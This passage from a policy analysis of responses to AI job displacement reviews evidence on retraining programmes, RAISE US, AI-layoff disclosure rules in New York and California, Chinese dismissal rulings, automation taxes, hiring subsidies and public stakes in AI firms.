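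People who pass screening can probably finish the course, and employers may be more willing to consider someone without a degree if an organisation they trust has vetted them. Year Up screened heavily and had the largest gains. The lottery took place after the screening, so the gains aren't simply a result of picking able people, but the trials can't show what would have happened to people who were screened out. A programme that admitted everyone would probably do worse.

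These conclusions rest on comparisons between eight programmes that differed in many ways at once. Some evidence suggests that the training itself matters. Two WorkAdvance providers first tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them, then largely stopped doing this. Later participants gained more, although the difference could be due to chance. MDRC, the research organisation that ran the trial, concludes from the long-term results that not all programmes of this type raise earnings.

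Some of the gains may also have come at the expense of other jobseekers. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which job-search help put some young people ahead of others in finding work where unemployment was high, but there was little sign of this where it was low. Industry-focused programmes reduce this risk by choosing industries that are short of staff. If AI cuts hiring in many office jobs at once, fewer industries will be short of staff.

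### General retraining has a weaker record

Most federal training money in the United States goes through a general programme under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, estimate that it spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for 200,000 people, or $2,500 each. Participants choose from more than 75,000 courses, with no comparable data on the courses' results.

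The best test took place under the previous version of the law. *Impacts of Training and Intensive Services*, by Schochet and McConnell, describes how researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 jobseekers to three groups. The first could use only basic services, the second could also get more intensive help from staff, and the third could get funded training as well. Over 30 months, the intensive help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person, or 7% to 20%, according to the research firm Mathematica. Access to funded training produced no clear additional gain.

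Sweden's councils also mostly provide intensive help from staff, so this trial is better evidence for their approach than their own re-employment figures are. The result on training is less conclusive, because people in the other two groups could still take courses with other funding, and 30 months may be too short to measure the gains. Project Quest's gains only became clear in the fourth year.

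Jacobs, of Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Canedy used 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 to study where participants went afterwards. Of those with usable records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Only about 5% received any training; the rest mostly got help with job search. They scored each person from −1 to 1, with half the score based on the change in pay and half on moving to less routine work. The median score was 0.01, so the typical participant saw almost no net change. Older participants were also less likely to succeed.

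Apprenticeships scored best, which fits the trial results, but they made up 2% of the training in 2023–24. People choose or qualify for apprenticeships in ways the records don't capture, so some of the apprenticeships' advantage probably isn't due to the training. The scores overall are probably too favourable, because they leave out people who had no earnings after training.

### How workers from exposed jobs fared

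The closest research on training and AI is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which matched about 108,000 people who took US federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who got only job-search help. In the nine months after training, trainees from occupations more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 (about 14%) more per quarter than their matches. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more.

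Workers who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, or 29% less. The study grouped people by the exposure of the job they were aiming for, not by what they learned, so this result doesn't mean that AI courses pay badly.

Hyman and colleagues later extended the data to 2024. Among people from highly exposed occupations, the gain rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and partly to more training in skills that complement AI.

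The large gains are hard to reconcile with the randomised trial, which found no gains from training. The job market was stronger in the later years, which may explain part of the difference. Caseworkers also decide who gets training, and they may pick people who would have done better anyway. The main sample includes only people who found work again, although the results barely change when Hyman and colleagues relax this rule. I trust the direction of the difference between target jobs more than the size of the gains.

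 Selection affects both groups of trainees, so it distorts a comparison between them less.

### RAISE US and the new programmes

In June 2026 Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help workers adapt to AI. It had secured more than $500 million and hoped to reach $1 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. It is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to Campus Technology's *AI Giants Back Nonprofit Focused on Workforce Transition* (2026). It plans to offer paid service years for school leavers, help displaced workers who want to start a business, and test wage insurance.

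Raimondo has called past federal retraining "ineffective" and expects little from Congress in the next few years, according to HCAMag's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers*. She hopes the federal government will later copy what works in the states.

Parts of the plan fit the evidence. The Decoder reports that RAISE US wants to bring state training closer to employers' needs, for example through apprenticeships, and to tie more public funding to whether participants find jobs instead of how many enrol. But a known weakness of payment by results is that providers paid for each person they place have a reason to pick applicants who would have found work anyway. They also have little reason to look for better-paid jobs, although better pay was the main benefit in the industry-focused trials.

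The launch statement, which the Rockefeller Foundation published, promises to measure outcomes before expanding what works. Those outcomes will show little about what works unless the pilots also follow similar people who don't take part, ideally with a lottery deciding who does.

RAISE US's $500 million is also small compared with the problem. WorkAdvance cost roughly $4,500 to $7,500 per person more than the services the comparison group used. If RAISE US spent all its money on training at that price, it could reach about 65,000 to 110,000 people, or less than 2% of the 6.1 million Americans in highly exposed jobs with little capacity to adapt. The program's influence will therefore depend on whether states change how they spend their own funds.

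The federal government's 2026 budget request would merge existing programmes into a $2.9 billion grant and reserve at least 10% of it for apprenticeships, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Apprenticeships now make up 2% of training.

### When the target job is exposed too

The most successful trials trained people for jobs in which AI can now do much of the work. Year Up prepared 18- to 24-year-olds for entry-level jobs in IT, business and finance, the kinds of jobs for which American employers seem to have cut back on hiring young people. Its 39% gain dates from before generative AI, and a new programme with the same courses might not repeat it.

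Training for less exposed work avoids this problem but brings others. The least exposed trainees in Hyman and colleagues' study were movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers, a member of the team told the Harvard Gazette (2025). A 52-year-old tax preparer may be unable to do such work or unwilling to take the pay cut. Health care is a better prospect, and Project Quest's gains there lasted at least 11 years. But if many displaced office workers train as nurses at once, the extra supply could hold down nurses' pay.

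Training can also become outdated before a worker recovers its cost. Suppose a year-long course costs the preparer $10,000 in fees and $30,000 in wages she could have earned instead. If it leads to a job that pays $8,000 a year more, she breaks even after five years. If a four-month course with $5,000 in fees and $10,000 in lost wages leads to the same job, she breaks even after about two years. If AI changes that job enough to make her training outdated after three years, only the short course will have been worth taking.

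Short courses are therefore safer when the future is uncertain, provided they lead to an equally good job, and the trials suggest that some do. Paying people while they learn, as apprenticeships do, reduces the loss further. It also helps if a provider can change what it teaches. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishing in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s, and it raised earnings in both periods. But AI may make such changes necessary every year or two, and a course that needs a long approval process can't keep up.

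### Courses in using AI

Many governments have chosen a cheaper remedy, teaching people to use AI in the jobs they already have. The United States is adding up to $224 million to this effort for as many as 56 state and territory hubs, according to Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*, or about $4 million each.

The case for such courses is that they are quick and that a lack of training holds people back. Hyman and colleagues note that 43% of workers in an earlier round of the Danish survey called the need for training the largest barrier to using ChatGPT. A firm is also more likely to keep a preparer who can use the assistant well.

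But her advantage leaves a colleague worse off. If all 100 preparers take the course, the firm still needs only 86 of them when demand is weak, and it may reach that number sooner because everyone works faster. Chatbot use has not visibly raised pay in Denmark. The skill may not stay scarce for long either, since vendors keep making the tools easier to use.

AI courses make more sense for people whose jobs will continue, or as part of training for a specific job. A preparer needs to know tax law to spot deductions that look wrong in the software's entries. If the 14 surplus preparers learned tax planning and used AI to prepare their advice, they could bring in new work for the firm. Whether that saves their jobs depends on how many clients will pay for the advice, which the firm should find out before it chooses the course.

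## Rules and taxes that slow or steer automation

Training and insurance help people after a firm decides to automate their work, but governments can also try to change that decision. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the possible measures into four groups. Brakes slow the automation of jobs to gain time, without discouraging firms from using AI in other ways. Steers push employers towards uses of AI that make workers more valuable, and workers towards less vulnerable occupations. Buffers, such as unemployment benefit, wage insurance and retraining, reduce the harm. Shifts are deeper changes, such as a shorter working week or public ownership of some of the wealth that AI creates.

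The table covers the main brakes and steers, plus public stakes in AI firms, a shift that American politicians discussed a lot in 2026.

| Measure | Trigger | Who acts | What changes for the firm | Way around it | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI layoffs | A mass layoff above a set size | Employer, reporting to the state | Publicity, little direct cost | Give another reason or cut fewer jobs at a time | Yes, in New York |
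| Limits on dismissal | Dismissing someone whom AI replaced | Employee, through a court | Each dismissal costs more | Leave vacancies unfilled | Yes, in China |
| Bans on replacing certain professions | AI doing a protected job | State | Full automation is illegal | Employ fewer people, each using AI | Yes, in Illinois |
| Tax on automation | Buying or using a tool that replaces people | Tax authority | Barely profitable tools become unprofitable | Relabel the tool or move the work | Only in models |
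| Subsidy for entry-level hiring | Employing a young worker | Government | Trainees cost less | Claim it for people the firm would have hired anyway | Yes, before generative AI |
| Public money for AI that assists workers | A grant or public contract | Public agencies | Better tools for assisting people | Use the tool to cut staff anyway | Barely |
| Public stakes in AI firms | Owning an AI company | Government | Nothing for firms that only use AI | Move the company abroad | Not as a way to share AI's gains |

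### New York's empty checkbox

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. Since March 2025 the notice form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and employers who tick it must name the technology.

In roughly the first year, New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* None cited automation. The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

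Employers cite AI more freely outside New York's legal notices of job cuts. In the first eleven months of 2025, US employers blamed it for 54,694 announced job cuts, a little under 5% of the total. At that rate, AI would have been a factor for about 1,300 of the workers in New York's notices. Announced cuts and legal notices don't cover the same firms, so the true number could be much lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

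The question's design probably explains part of the gap. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the state changed the form without changing the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. Employers also seem to risk nothing by leaving the box empty, whereas ticking it brings bad publicity and perhaps a dispute with staff.

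California has tried to be more specific with SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". It requires the employer to state how many jobs are being lost to automation, in which occupations, which of the workers' tasks software will take over, and what type of system it is (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). Workers can check these claims against their own experience. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives July 2027 as the start date, but the law sets no date, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. Connecticut has had a similar rule in force since October.

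The obligation is still light. In California, it covers workplaces with at least 75 people that lay off 50 or more within 30 days. The civil penalty is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 over the 60-day notice period, while 50 preparers earning $60,000 each cost $3 million a year. The tax firm that wants to cut 14 of its 100 preparers would not have to file a notice there or in New York, where the minimum is 25 full-time employees making up a third of the site.

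According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), earlier drafts of the bill would have given displaced workers 90 days' notice and the first chance at other jobs with their employer. Firms would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators dropped all of these provisions, and the law now requires only a state report by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The hiring notice was the provision most directly related to the harm that payroll data show for young workers.

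Regular reports could cover hiring even when no layoff has occurred. In 2026, the New York legislature passed an AI Labor Information Act that would make listed companies and firms with more than 50 employees report every year on jobs and hours lost to AI, jobs gained, and posts they chose not to refill. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 27 August, when its sponsors publicly urged her to, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed quarterly reports from large companies and federal agencies in November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. The required figures would include layoffs, unfilled positions, new hiring and retraining, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Neither version has become law.

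GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six such federal bills between March 2025 and March 2026, mainly about collecting data and supporting training, and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Investigators had similar trouble deciding which layoffs trade had caused. Unlike a layoff notice, an annual count of jobs by occupation would be useful even if firms got the cause of layoffs wrong, because researchers could compare it with each firm's account of its AI use.

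### Making dismissal more expensive

In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou, a centre of China's AI industry, published a ruling that changes the cost of replacing a worker with AI. The employee, Zhou, checked AI-generated sentences. When the company decided that AI could do this too, it offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000 (Caixin Global, 2026). He refused and the company dismissed him.

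Chinese law lets an employer end a contract with ordinary severance when a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In one case, a company argued that AI was such a change, but arbitrators and two courts disagreed. According to the reasoning quoted by WHRO (2026), the dismissal was unlawful because the company was not downsizing or in difficulty. Jungco (2026) reports in *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* that the company was ordered to pay more than 260,000 yuan, about $38,000.

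A Beijing arbitration panel had reached the same conclusion in the case of a man who collected map data by hand. It said that switching to AI was a business choice, not an uncontrollable event, and that the company was passing the cost of its choice to the employee, according to NPR's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

Unlawful dismissal in China costs double the statutory severance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The statutory rate is a month's pay for each year of service, with a ceiling for high earners. If the tax firm were Chinese and its 14 surplus preparers had ten years' service each, dismissing them unlawfully would cost 280 months' pay, or about 19% of the department's annual costs. The productive assistant saves 14% a year, so the firm would recover that in 16 months. With the so-so version, the firm would dismiss 19 people at a cost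 of 25% of annual costs and need more than 12 years to recover it. The deterrent is four times as strong as under the German social plan.

Both Chinese rulings concern individual dismissals, and the courts publish such "typical cases" as guidance, not as binding precedent. Headlines saying that Chinese firms can't replace workers with AI therefore overstate them. The same labour law allows collective layoffs for major technological innovation if the employer has first tried to change the contracts and has heard the views of the union or the staff. Chinese employers can also let fixed-term contracts expire or choose not to hire. French law likewise allows economic dismissals because of technological change.

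American states have mostly regulated who decides to discipline or dismiss workers, rather than the reasons for doing so. California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems for these decisions and requires a person to corroborate the result when they rely primarily on one, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The law still allows a manager to review a team's work, conclude that an AI assistant does it, and dismiss the whole team.

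A few states protect whole professions instead. In 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Legislators elsewhere have proposed the same for journalists and truck drivers, according to Brookings. These laws stop a clinic from replacing its therapists with a chatbot, but probably not from giving them note-writing software and then employing fewer of them.

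### Why software has a tax advantage

In most rich countries, firms owe taxes when they employ people that they don't owe when they buy software. American firms can deduct both wages and AI subscriptions from their profits, but they owe the 7.65% employer payroll tax only on wages. Suppose an American tax preparation firm spends $16 per return on typing, including that payroll tax. Without the tax, the typing would cost about $14.90. If software can do it for $15.50, the firm automates only because of the tax.

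*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In the paper's model, rebalancing the two taxes would raise employment by about 4%. Congress has since moved the other way, making immediate write-offs for equipment permanent in 2025.

A government can remove automation's tax advantage over labour by taxing labour less, which reduces revenue, or by taxing automation more. South Korea took a small step towards taxing automation more in 2017, when it reduced a tax credit for firms that invest in automation. The press called this the first robot tax, although it reduced a subsidy and did not add a new tax.

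### How high an automation tax should be

The best argument for a tax on automation is that it would stop the so-so version of the assistant but not the productive one. The so-so version does for 14 what people did for 16, so a 15% tax would raise its cost to 16.1 and the firm would keep its preparers. The same tax would raise the cost of the productive version from 2 to 2.3, and the firm would still adopt it.

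Economists usually advise against taxing machines, because a government can let firms produce as cheaply as possible and then redistribute income. The argument for an exception is that redistribution is imperfect, because governments can tax people based on their income but not on how badly technology has hurt them, and high income taxes discourage work. A tax on robots raises the pay of workers who compete with robots, which reduces the need to redistribute through income tax.

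*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2022) models a robot tax over several generations. People choose between routine and non-routine work when they are young and can't switch later. As robots get cheaper, pay for routine work falls. A robot tax helps older routine workers who can no longer leave, but it also makes routine work more attractive to young people who could still choose something else. The best tax in the model is therefore positive while those older workers are still working, shrinks as they retire, and ends at zero.

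In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derive a formula for the best tax on robots. The formula needs few assumptions about how the economy works and relies mainly on an estimate of how an additional robot changes pay for low earners compared with high earners. Using American data on industrial robots, they put the best tax between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also show that this tax can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises, because it depends on how much one more robot widens the pay gap, not on how wide the gap already is.

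These rates are small. At 3.7%, the so-so assistant would cost 14.5 instead of 14, and the firm would still buy it. The tax would change a firm's decision only where software and people cost nearly the same. It would also raise little money, about 0.07 per return on the productive assistant. The typing that assistant replaced brought in about 4 in labour taxes at a 25% rate, and that revenue would be lost at least until the preparers find other work. Like Guerreiro and colleagues, Beraja and Zorzi favour a temporary tax.

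Both studies are about robots, and AI could change both whether a tax is justified and how long it should last. If AI mainly lowered the pay of well-paid analysts and lawyers, it would narrow the pay gap, and the same reasoning would support no tax or even a subsidy. So far AI seems to have hurt young people, and it threatens clerical workers most, which fits the case for a tax better. Guerreiro and colleagues let the tax fade because young people can see which jobs to avoid. If AI keeps moving into occupations that looked safe when people trained for them, more workers will get stuck in them, over a longer period.

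### Lost output, moved work and the word "automation"

The first objection is lost productivity. A tax that stops only so-so tools reduces productivity little at first, because those tools save little. But an assistant that costs 14 this year might cost 2 in three years, and firms that put off using the poor version would be late to adopt the good one. Higher taxes also stop a larger number of productive tools.

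Work can also move abroad. If the tax firm owed 15% on its assistant, it could send clients' papers to a foreign company that uses the same software untaxed. The preparers would still lose the typing work, and the country would lose the tax. A government could tax imported services at the same rate, but it would need to know how the foreign supplier produced them. Dismissal rules have a milder version of this problem, since a multinational can expand where the rules are weaker.

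Probably the most difficult objection to an automation tax is that nobody can define automation well enough to tax it. An industrial robot is a separate machine with its own price, but an AI feature may be added to accounting software that the firm already pays for. The same program can automate one task and help workers with another. Only the firm knows which the program is doing, and the tax would give the firm a reason to claim that it only helps workers.

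Some proposals listed by Brookings would tax tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Tokens are easy to count, but the tax would apply equally to a tax preparer's question about an obscure deduction and to the work of a system that replaced her colleague. A firm could also avoid it by running an open model on its own computers. New York bills that would tax companies that replace workers, or withhold subsidies from them, need a legal test for replacement. Employers have left the automation checkbox on the state's layoff notices empty, which suggests they would not report replacing workers. The European Parliament voted down a robot tax in 2017.

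One advantage of withholding subsidies over a tax is that firms have to apply for the money. Singapore's grants for company training committees already work this way.

### Paying firms to hire beginners

A government needs to know only a person's age and wage to run a hiring subsidy, so it doesn't have to define automation. The subsidy also reaches applicants whom dismissal rules, severance and wage insurance don't cover.

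In the best-known test of cutting payroll taxes, Sweden reduced the tax on young workers from about 31% of pay to about 15% between 2007 and 2009. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019) that employment in the age group rose by two to three percentage points, but take-home pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older workers. They later found that the employment gain lasted after the tax cut ended.

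Much of the money went to jobs that would have existed anyway. Suppose a tax firm hires ten trainees a year at $40,000 each, and a subsidy of 16% of pay leads it to hire eleven. The government pays $6,400 for each of the eleven, so it spends about $70,000 to add one job.

AI may also make the subsidy too small to work. If software does the typing, a trainee who costs $40,000 might do work worth only $25,000 in the first year, and $6,400 doesn't cover the $15,000 gap. If the state covered the whole gap, it would in effect be paying for training. It would then make sense to call it a training subsidy and require the firm to teach the trainee advisory work, as an apprenticeship does. Nobody has tested a subsidy of this kind against generative AI.

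### Public money for AI that assists workers

Governments can also try to influence which tools get built. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that public investment, procurement and the tax code should favour such technologies. For example, a state tax office could order an assistant that helps less experienced staff handle unusual returns by explaining them, instead of one that closes cases by itself.

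Governments buy enough that they can probably influence what suppliers build without policing private firms. Choosing tools that help workers is harder. An AI assistant that lets junior tax staff handle difficult returns helps them but makes their senior colleagues' knowledge less scarce, much as satellite navigation did with taxi drivers' knowledge of routes. The tax office could also use a faster tool to cut staff. Public funding of pro-worker AI is still mostly a research programme and has not yet been tested as a policy.

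### Public stakes in AI firms

In June 2026 President Trump was preparing to meet the heads of AI companies to discuss government stakes in their firms, according to *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026). The same month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, with a one-time 50% tax on each AI company's stock. Senator Elizabeth Warren prefers higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. OpenAI has described a fund that would give the public a share in AI companies, and Anthropic has argued for a capital account for every American.

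A public stake in AI companies changes who profits from automation but doesn't affect the tax firm's decision about whether to automate. Brookings puts Anthropic and OpenAI among companies worth around $1 trillion. If a public fund owned half of each, its stake would be worth about $1 trillion, and paying out 4% a year would at first give each American about $120 annually. A displaced tax preparer needs far more than that, so the fund would matter to her only if AI companies became many times more valuable, which is the situation its supporters have in mind.

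Public funds of this type work for other assets. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually $1,000 to $2,000. The American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but for industrial policy, not to pay dividends to citizens.

Critics would object that the 50% levy in Sanders's plan discourages investment and encourages companies to move before it applies. A smaller stake, bought or negotiated, would avoid most of these problems but raise less money. Either approach would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. If the public's dividend grew with AI sales, a future government would have one more reason not to slow automation.
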